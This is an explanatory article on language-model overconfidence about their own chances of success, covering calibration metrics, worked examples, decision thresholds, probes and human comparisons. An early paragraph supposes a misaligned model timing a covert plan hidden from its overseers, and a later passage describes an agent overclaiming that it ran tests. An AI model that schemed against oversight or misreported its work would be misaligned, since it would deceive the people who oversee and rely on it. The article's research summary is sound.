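# Overconfidence of language models about their own abilities and chances of success

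## What it means for a model to judge its own chances

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It produces text, which lets it answer exam questions, write code and plan work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Researchers can ask a model or an agent how likely it is to succeed at a task, let it try, and compare its estimate with the result. Researchers mostly find that models are overconfident, meaning that they succeed less often than their estimates imply.

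Errors in a model's estimate of its own chances do the most damage where failure has serious consequences, because the model needs to recognize when not to act. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) start from this problem in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asking whether a model knows how likely it is to succeed before it acts in such situations. The question matters for safety as well as usefulness. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might consider a covert plan, which it hides from the people overseeing it and which has serious consequences for the model if it fails or is discovered. Such a model would benefit from waiting if its chances were poor, but it would need an accurate estimate of them to recognize this.

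Measuring a model's overconfidence starts with its stated confidence, the probability of success it gives in words or numbers when asked. Researchers can score this against outcomes in several ways, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same model.

### Ten tasks worked by hand

Suppose an agent states its odds on ten coding tasks and then attempts all ten. Five succeed.

| Task | Stated odds | Outcome | Squared error |
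|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | success | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 90% | success | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 90% | failure | 0.8100 |
| 4 | 85% | success | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 80% | success | 0.0400 |
| 6 | 80% | failure | 0.6400 |
| 7 | 75% | failure | 0.5625 |
| 8 | 70% | success | 0.0900 |
| 9 | 70% | failure | 0.4900 |
| 10 | 65% | failure | 0.4225 |

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, which is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. The ten stated odds average 80% and half the tasks succeed, so the gap is 30 points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. The gap is meaningful only if the success rate is correct, and sometimes it isn't. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on a simulated customer-service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. The agents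 looked better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks, because when an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task is marked as failing and counts as overconfident.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the gap. A model that gives 100% to every task it fails and 0% to every task it passes has a gap of zero if it passes half of them, even though every estimate is wrong. Calibration requires stated odds to match outcomes at every level, so that about 70% of the tasks given 70% succeed, about 20% of those given 20%, and so on. It is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute difference between mean stated odds and success rate across bins of stated odds (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), weighted by the number of tasks in each bin. Here the bin from 90% up holds tasks 1 to 3, with mean stated odds of 91.7% and a success rate of 66.7%, a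 difference of 25 points. The next bins down have differences of 15, 38.3 and 65 points. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the ECE is 0.30, the same as the gap, because the agent is overconfident in every bin and so no errors cancel.

The Brier score does not require bins. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for weather forecasts, which meteorologists had trouble agreeing how to grade. As used for language models, it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The last column of the table sums to 3.09, almost all of it from the five failures, so the Brier score is 0.309.

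The error is squared so that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is p and the model states q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The choice of q affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. With a true chance of 60%, the expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises, so the model would score best by claiming 100%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the Brier version of this argument to justify training an agent on the squared error of its stated probability of success.

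Discrimination is the ability to give higher odds to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Researchers measure it with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a paper for radiologists, showed that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For agents, it is the probability that a randomly chosen successful task gets higher odds than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

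Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success at 95% ranks above all five failures (5 points). The one at 90% ranks above four and ties with one (4.5), the one at 85% ranks above four (4), the one at 80% ranks above three and ties with one (3.5), and the one at 70% ranks above one and ties with one (1.5). The total is 18.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.74. The treatment of ties matters because models tend to give round numbers and often repeat them. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit, which would lower this agent's score to 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

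Ten tasks are far too few to judge a model, though they are enough to show the arithmetic. Even with 100 tasks, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports one AUROC of 0.62 with a wide 95% interval, from 0.50 to 0.75.

### Calibrated and useless, biased and informative

A model that answers 50% for each of the same ten tasks, and succeeds at half of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing between tasks. *Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) makes the general point that a signal that always outputs the average accuracy has no calibration error and no practical use. The table below compares this model with the original agent, and with the original agent after each of its estimates is lowered by 30 points.

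| Stated odds | Gap | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.309 | 0.74 |
| 50% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Original agent, minus 30 points | 0 | 0.12 | 0.219 | 0.74 |

The original agent has a worse Brier score than the model with no information about individual tasks. Its ranking is informative, but its bias worsens the score more than the ranking improves it. Subtracting 30 points from every estimate removes the bias and lowers the Brier score by the square of the gap (0.3² = 0.09). The AUROC doesn't change, because the estimates stay in the same order. This is the simplest case of recalibration, which corrects stated probabilities using a rule fitted to past outcomes. Recalibration can fix estimates that are biased but informative, but it can't help the model that gives 50% for every task, since no rule applied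 to a constant will separate successes from failures.

The Brier score combines two qualities, and *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) shows how to separate them. The first term is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the success rate among tasks given that probability. The second, called refinement, is the average of s(1 − s), where s is that success rate. It is small when the model sorts tasks into groups that nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. A model that always states 50% and succeeds on half its tasks gets 0 for the first term and 0.25 for the second. Brier scores from tests of different difficulty can't be compared directly, because a model that always states its true success rate scores 0.25 when half the tasks succeed but 0.1875 when a quarter do. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang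 and colleagues, 2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, uses 0.1875 as its baseline for honest random guessing, and five of the fifteen models tested did worse.

The same researchers warn that ECE is sensitive to the number of bins. In the bottom row of the table, identical estimates and outcomes give an ECE of 0.12 with ten bins, 0.07 with five, and zero with one.

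In real agents, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were noticeably better calibrated on both of their benchmarks. On one of them, a set of web-browsing and file-handling tasks, discrimination had not improved, and in some of the newest models it had gotten worse. A model described as "better calibrated" may therefore still be unable to predict which of its attempts will fail.

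### Before, during and after the attempt

An estimate also depends on when the researcher asks for it.

A model makes an in-advance estimate before attempting a task, so this is the estimate that matters for deciding whether to start. Researchers differ in what they let the model see first. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on command-line tasks, the model reads only the task instruction, and the researchers average five separate estimates. Kaddour and colleagues let an agent read the code repository but not run or change anything. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, the text a reasoning model works through before answering, because the model could use it to solve a short task completely while forming its "advance" estimate.

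Hathidara defines the target of a mid-task estimate as the probability that the whole attempt eventually succeeds, given what has happened so far. This differs from the probability that the latest step was correct, because an agent can take ten sensible steps and still fail. Mid-task estimates need care in scoring because position in the task helps predict success. In Hathidara's recordings of a small agent in three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached AUROCs of about 0.79 to 0.86. An agent can therefore score well on all steps pooled together without any insight into the particular attempt.

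A model makes an after-the-fact estimate once the answer or piece of work exists. It has more information by then, and the estimate helps decide whether to trust the result rather than whether to start the task. Sometimes the agent that did the work makes the estimate. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, a fresh agent built on the same underlying model reads the proposed code and judges it.

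An agent's estimate of its chances is different from a report that the work is done. The estimate is about an outcome the agent doesn't yet know, so it should be graded over many tasks. A report describes what the agent did, and a reader can check a single report against the record of the agent's actions. For example, an agent could run the tests and honestly estimate a 60% chance that its code works. If it says it ran the tests when it didn't, it is overclaiming, even if the code works.

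### When an attempt pays

How much accuracy a model needs depends on the stakes. Let success bring a gain r, let failure bring a loss c, and let declining bring nothing. With probability of success p, an attempt is worth pr − (1 − p)c on average. That is positive when

p > c/(r + c).

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for answering questions. A right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses λ, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

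If success gains r and failure loses r, a task is worth attempting only when its chance of success is above 50%. A model that overestimates its chances by 30 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, will attempt every task with a true chance above 20%. That includes all the tasks between 20% and 50%, where the expected result is a loss. If the true chance is 30%, for example, the model estimates 60%, attempts the task, and loses 0.4r on average.

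When the loss c is nine times the gain r, the threshold is 90%, and a model that overestimates its odds by 30 points attempts any task with true odds above 60%. It rates a task with true odds of 65% at 95%, and the average result of attempting that task is 0.65r − 0.35 × 9r, a loss of 2.5r. The range of true odds that leads to bad decisions is as wide as before, but each bad decision loses much more on average, because the average result of an attempt is (r + c) times the difference between the true odds and the threshold.

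When failing is no worse than not trying, any chance of success justifies an attempt, so overconfidence doesn't change the decision. An example is an exam that marks a wrong answer no lower than a blank.

The ten tasks show what discrimination adds. At equal stakes of one dollar, the original agent accepts everything and breaks even, with five wins and five losses. The model that says 50% sits exactly on the threshold, and it breaks even whether it takes every task or none. The corrected agent accepts tasks 1 to 4, wins three and loses one, and comes out two dollars ahead. (Tasks 5 and 6 now sit on the threshold, and their results cancel.)

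If declining preserves a later opportunity worth w, the threshold rises to (c + w)/(r + c), so the model should decline more often. The rule also assumes that losing a dollar hurts as much as winning one helps. A risk-averse model requires better odds, which can hide its overconfidence. For example, a model whose estimates are 30 points too high and whose threshold is 80% makes the same choices as a model with accurate estimates and a threshold of 50%.

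Wang and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. They told models the penalty for a wrong answer, varied it from 0.1 to 100, and let them abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. The models' stated confidence and rate of abstention didn't change much with the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence in deciding made little difference. The researchers then made the decision for each model by applying the threshold to its stated confidence. On a set of very hard academic questions, with penalties of 10 and up, GPT-5-nano's average score (scaled for the size of the penalty) rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, the score for never answering. Gemini 3 Flash also improved, but only to −0.17, because its stated confidence, which averaged 89%, was inflated and the rule still let it answer too often.

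Barkan and colleagues offered models paid coding contracts and found, by contrast, that each model fairly consistently accepted those where its stated odds of success were above a threshold. The results are compatible because the stakes were always one dollar won or lost, so a model could look consistent without ever adjusting its threshold to a larger penalty.

They also take that consistency as evidence that stated odds reflect what the model really expects. Their prompt weakens this evidence because it asked for the odds and the decision in the same reply, so the model may just have kept the two in line. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemma 3 was given short factual questions, its numerical confidence differed markedly between questions it chose to answer and questions it declined, but hardly at all between right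 and wrong answers. Odds like those would predict the model's choices well but would be a poor guide to whether it succeeds.

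## Early evidence that models know which questions they can answer

Early results were more encouraging than the later findings of overconfidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could often predict which questions they would answer correctly. Most of the confidence estimates came from the models' internal probabilities rather than from percentages the models wrote.

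A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If a question has options labeled (A) to (D), a researcher can read the probability the model gives to each letter. Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its answer, such as "90%". A model can give option B a probability of 60% and still write that it is 90% sure, because nothing in how it produces text makes the two numbers match.

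Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Almost all their experiments used models trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. On a wide range of multiple-choice questions, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters of the answer options, and calibration nearly always improved with size. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell substantially, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

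### Judging an answer, and predicting one

The researchers got an estimate for a free-form answer by turning it into a multiple-choice question. The model first answers the original question. The researchers then give it the question again with its own answer as the "proposed answer", followed by the options (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model gives to (A), called P(True), is an estimate made after it has answered.

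Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding twenty worked examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. Larger models did better, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. However, models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models, and the researchers suggest that a model may be overconfident about its own answers.

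P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 of the answers were right, the target for that question was two thirds. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model, including this output, to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. They read the estimate at the last token of the question. They also tried training models to write their confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gains.

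The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how it did on other kinds of question, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four kinds listed.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four kinds: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
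| Completing a story | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, discrimination carried over to other tasks to some extent, and more so in larger models, but calibration often did not. On arithmetic, discrimination was excellent, but the Brier score was more than four times as high as after direct training. On story completion, the model assigned low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. Most of these calibration errors were underconfidence. GSM8K was new to the model under both the trivia-only and the broader training, and there the broader training improved calibration but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

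P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, even though the researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without added context.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

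Companies turn a text predictor into a chatbot through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick check on RLHF versions of their own models and found them badly calibrated. A single correction, raising the "temperature" of the probabilities to 2.5, mostly fixed this on three tests. Raising the temperature pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle, so with two options, 99% becomes about 86%.

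OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern in a much stronger model. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and less so afterwards, according to Calibration Ledger's summary, *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*. The measurement used the probabilities of the answer options, according to 1cademy's course notes, *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment*. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the decline, because OpenAI found the two versions equally accurate, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

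A better explanation is what each kind of training rewards. Learning to predict text uses a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by giving each possible next token its true probability. Training on people's preferences rewards the response they like best, so a model can gain by putting nearly all its probability on that response. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The original version and one trained to imitate example responses, both trained with proper scoring rules, were better calibrated than a third version that was also given preference training.

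The damage seems to be partly reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that using a small pre-trained model as a reference reduced the calibration error of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, from 21% to 7%.

None of this shows that GPT-4 could have stated accurate odds before RLHF, because OpenAI measured the probabilities the model assigned to answer options. Those probabilities can differ greatly from the odds a model states. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open models, all small enough to run on one graphics card, to state their chance of answering multiple-choice questions correctly. The stated chances had almost no correlation with the models' actual accuracy (0.04 on average).

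### Reading the odds from a model's activations

As a model processes a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether these numbers can be used to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be right. Unlike P(IK), this method doesn't require retraining the model.

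The researchers gave trivia questions to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in the space of activations, and they scored each new question by how far its activations lay along it. A tool that reads information out of activations like this is called a probe. This probe worked as well when built from 2,560 questions as from the full set of about 48,500.

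The researchers compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with an "assessor", a classifier given only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text. They fitted the probe and the assessor on trivia only. The table gives the AUROC of each method for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
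| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

On the four factual sets, the probe beat stated confidence for all six models. The difference was clearest for Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated confidence was no better than chance on any of the four, while the probe scored between 0.68 and 0.80. The results on the two math sets were less clear. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence beat the probe on both, and on GSM8K the probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60 for every model.

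The activations may still contain information about success in math, despite the failure on GSM8K. A direction fitted on one of the other sets usually worked reasonably well when tested on the same kind of question. But the directions from the smaller sets were mostly unrelated to each other, so some of them probably picked up features of one kind of question that happen to correlate with success. The probe's score is also not a probability, so these results test its discrimination but not its calibration.

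Yax and colleagues trained their ten models to predict their own accuracy before answering, with a probe reading the estimate from each model's final layer. On new topics, the estimates' average correlation with accuracy was 0.73, higher than for stated confidence, although part of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of text. The estimates followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model's probability concentrates on one option, whether right or wrong.

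Consistency and accuracy usually go together, since a competent model tends to pick the right option consistently. The exception is when a model reliably picks the same wrong option. One model trained on medical questions gave high confidence estimates to many questions that it almost always got wrong. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Estimates like these can identify questions that a model answers inconsistently, but they will miss errors that it makes every time.

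### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A good prediction might reflect only how hard a question is in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text, using 1,476 trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. P(IK) therefore carried a little information about the particular model.

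Later researchers asked whether a model has "privileged" knowledge of its own correctness that an outside observer couldn't get. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, which weakens the comparison, because always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate. When the researchers also showed the predictors the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers itself.

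A record of past performance helped more. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on the successes and failures of eight models. On average, it predicted a model's results better than a predictor trained on that model's record alone.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can hide privileged knowledge. The models tested matched in correctness on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts another's. The researchers fitted probes to predict a model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage.

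They then kept only the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done. A small advantage appeared on factual questions, mostly 0.015 to 0.035 in AUROC. It was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from what the particular model has memorized. No advantage appeared in math, where a problem's structure seems to determine its difficulty for every model. The main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results.

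Research on other kinds of self-knowledge is also divided. *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained to predict its own behavior was more accurate than a second model trained to predict the first model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers predict what it will do next better than explanations from other models that gave the same answers.

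By contrast, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found no evidence that the models had special access to their own knowledge of grammar. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own predictions did. Training can improve a model's predictions about itself, but Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, caution that the gains may not come from access to its internal decision process.

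Privileged access isn't essential for judging the odds of success, because a model can still avoid bad attempts by predicting its failures from the general difficulty of a task. But the model has to use this information, and a successful probe shows only that a researcher can extract it.

### Information inside a model and what the model does with it

Some of this information does affect a model's behavior. In the experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, some models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being invited to, and those questions had the lowest probe scores, below those the models answered incorrectly. The researchers had counted these replies as errors when fitting the probe, which may explain part of the pattern.

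Much of what a model knows about which questions it can answer doesn't show in what it says. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that a pre-trained model already holds a weak signal of its own reliability but expresses it poorly. Before they trained their model to state its confidence accurately, it gave high confidence to both right and wrong answers. The training changed the model's internal representations fairly little, which fits the view that the model mostly learned to report a signal it already had.

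A signal that the model doesn't express may not guide its choices either. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested may have had more accurate information in their activations, but they still accepted coding contracts they went on to fail.

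## People and chatbots estimating their own scores

People misjudge themselves too, so it helps to compare a chatbot's estimates with human estimates on the same task. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran five such comparisons between late 2023 and March 2025 for *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). They recruited 992 American participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and entered the same tasks by hand into free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (first called Bard). The last two studies added Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. Participants rated the chance that each answer was right and estimated their total score.

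### Predicting football games and film awards

In the first study, people and chatbots predicted the winners of National Football League games over ten weeks of the 2023–24 season. About 50 new people took part each week, while each chatbot answered once a week. In the second, 106 people picked winners in nine categories of the 2024 Academy Awards the day before the ceremony, and each chatbot did so 15 times. In both studies, the people and chatbots received background information, such as team records or box office revenue, and estimated their scores after making their predictions but before the results were known.

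| | Football: correct / estimated | Academy Awards, out of 9: correct / estimated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% / 58.7% | 3.65 / 4.29 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% / 67.1% | 5.20 / 5.83 |
| Bard, then Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 56.7% / 65.7% | 6.13 / 6.13 |

The group averages make people look more accurate than they were, because high and low estimates cancel out. In the football study, the average person's estimate was 15.7 percentage points away from their own score. ChatGPT's was 9.4 points away, even though its estimate stayed close to 67% every week. With about 15 games a week, luck alone typically moves a score by about 12 points, so it is hard to be more accurate than a steady estimate near the long-run success rate.

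These two studies included too few chatbot runs to provide much evidence about the chatbots. They also mostly test the ability to judge how predictable an event is, which is different from knowing one's own abilities.

### Estimates before and after a task

The other three studies asked for an estimate both before and after the task. In one, 164 people played a game like Pictionary, trying to identify quick sketches by amateur artists. They practiced on five sketches and saw the correct answers, then estimated how many of the next 20 they would get right. They went through those 20 without feedback and estimated their score again. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times.

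Two trivia studies followed the same pattern, each with 110 people and 100 runs per chatbot. The first had 22 questions on whether a number was above or below a given value, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The second had 30 questions about things like sports teams' grades and bookstore prices at an unnamed university, based on data that wasn't on the internet. Guessing would get half the questions right in either study.

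The last column of the table gives the average distance between a participant's estimate and their own score, first for the estimate made before the task and then for the one made after.

| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after | Average error, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 | 2.95 / 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 | 1.47 / 3.67 |
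| | Gemini | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 | 9.10 / 13.47 |
| General trivia (22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 | 3.51 / 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 | 3.39 / 3.42 |
| | Gemini | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 | 4.94 / 6.65 |
| | Sonnet | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 | 2.15 / 1.44 |
| | Haiku | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 | 2.50 / 2.07 |
| University trivia (30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 | 4.84 / 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 | 6.39 / 6.62 |
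| | Gemini | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 | 1.57 / 3.58 |
| | Sonnet | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 | 1.08 / 1.50 |
| | Haiku | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 | 3.98 / 3.64 |

People, too, were overconfident before the task in two of the three studies. Sonnet underestimated its scores in both of the studies it took part in, but the other chatbots always overestimated theirs in advance, often by much more than people did. In the university trivia, for example, ChatGPT overestimated its score by 21 percentage points, compared with 8 for people.

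Gemini had the largest error in the sketch game. It identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, yet afterwards it estimated more than 14. It overestimated its score by 46 percentage points before the game and by 67 after it. Gemini had seen the answers to the five practice sketches before its first estimate. Judging by its success rate in the game, it had probably missed nearly all of them.

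ChatGPT's results in the same game are more informative because it was about as good as people at identifying sketches and made almost the same estimate beforehand. After the game, people lowered their average estimate slightly, while ChatGPT raised its own by almost three sketches. A difference in skill or initial confidence therefore can't explain the gap between their second estimates.

The chatbots were no worse than people at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, where 0.50 is chance. In the sketch game, the AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, although Gemini's figure rests on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600. In the general trivia, people scored 0.50 and Sonnet 0.65. In the university trivia, neither people nor any chatbot scored above 0.58. These figures pool all participants' answers. When Cash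 and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each participant and averaged the results, people did somewhat better, and in the university trivia they beat Sonnet by 0.57 to 0.53.

### Whether people learned from the task

Both people and some chatbots estimated their scores more accurately after some tasks, although Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University news article about the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Haiku's average error shrank after both trivia tasks, and Sonnet's shrank after one of them. People's error fell clearly in the sketch game, but their improvement in the university trivia was only marginally significant. In the general trivia, people's error didn't shrink, because their average estimate was accurate at first and they then lowered it to 9.69, less than the 11 they could expect from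 guessing.

People lowered their average estimate after all three tasks, so some of their apparent learning could be a general loss of confidence after a difficult task. That would make estimates more accurate for people who started too high and less accurate for those who started about right. The chatbots raised their average estimate in eight of ten cases, and both exceptions were Haiku.

In the sketch game, people's average estimate fell by 0.23 sketches. If everyone had lowered their estimate by that amount, the average error could have fallen by at most 0.23. It fell by 0.59, so some people must have made larger or different changes that brought them closer to their own scores. But estimates also became less spread out, so part of the improvement may come from extreme estimates moving toward the middle.

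Other experiments suggest that people learn only a limited amount about their own performance. In *Overconfidence*, 150 people took a general knowledge test, and telling them their results had no significant effect on their overconfidence. Their calibration improved in later rounds, but only on hard questions. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes with full feedback after each one, and found no significant overall change in overestimation across the session.

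Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use the experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots can't. That would explain why ChatGPT and Gemini didn't improve, but it doesn't easily explain Haiku's results. The chatbot evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because repeated conversations with one model are much more alike than answers from different people. In the general trivia, the standard deviation of estimates made afterwards was 3.78 questions among people and 0.66 across ChatGPT's 100 runs.

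Chatbots may therefore fail to learn from their own performance more often than people do, but these studies don't establish a general difference. Participants also received no feedback during the main tasks, so the studies test only whether they notice how well they are doing without being told. Barkan and colleagues let models experience success and failure within a session. Many still failed to learn from it, though Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tries to provide such experience by giving a model a record of its own graded attempts.

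### How far estimates move with difficulty

A participant can also be overconfident because their estimate doesn't fall enough when the questions get harder. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect in people and in language models, mainly GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers gave the models ten questions at a time. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had gotten right. In another, it only estimated how many it could answer, and the researchers tested its accuracy separately.

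The human figures come from Moore and Healy's participants, who estimated their scores after each ten-question quiz but before seeing the answers. The table compares these figures with those for GPT-4o on two sets of 100 open-ended factual questions, and for Llama 3.2 90B on high school and expert physics.

| | Easier questions: correct / estimated | Harder questions: correct / estimated |
|---|---|---|
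| People, after answering | 88.6% / 86.4% | 7.1% / 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, after answering | 74% / 78% | 36% / 78% |
| GPT-4o, without answering | 74% / 75% | 36% / 25% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, after answering | 61.3% / 86.7% | 42.8% / 81.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, without answering | 62.7% / 80.0% | 42.2% / 73.9% |

People's scores fell by 81.5 points between the easy and hard quizzes, and their estimates fell by 71.4. GPT-4o's score fell by 38 points, but its estimate after answering didn't change. The comparison is indirect because Xu and colleagues couldn't use the questions that people had answered. The hard quizzes for people were also so difficult that most people could probably tell they had done badly.

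When GPT-4o didn't have to answer the questions, its estimates varied strongly with difficulty, but it became underconfident on the harder set. Llama's estimates fell by about seven points on both sets, which reduced its overconfidence but did not make it more sensitive to difficulty.

Xu and colleagues also compared the answer-free estimates with a standard prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence rating together. Across nine sets of science questions, GPT-4o's average ECE fell from 23.2% with the standard prompt to 13.2% with the answer-free method, a 43% reduction. (The paper gives 58%, but the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet appear to be swapped in its table.) The improvement came on hard questions. On college biology, which was easy for Claude 3 Sonnet, the answer-free method raised that model's ECE from 4.2% to 17.1%.

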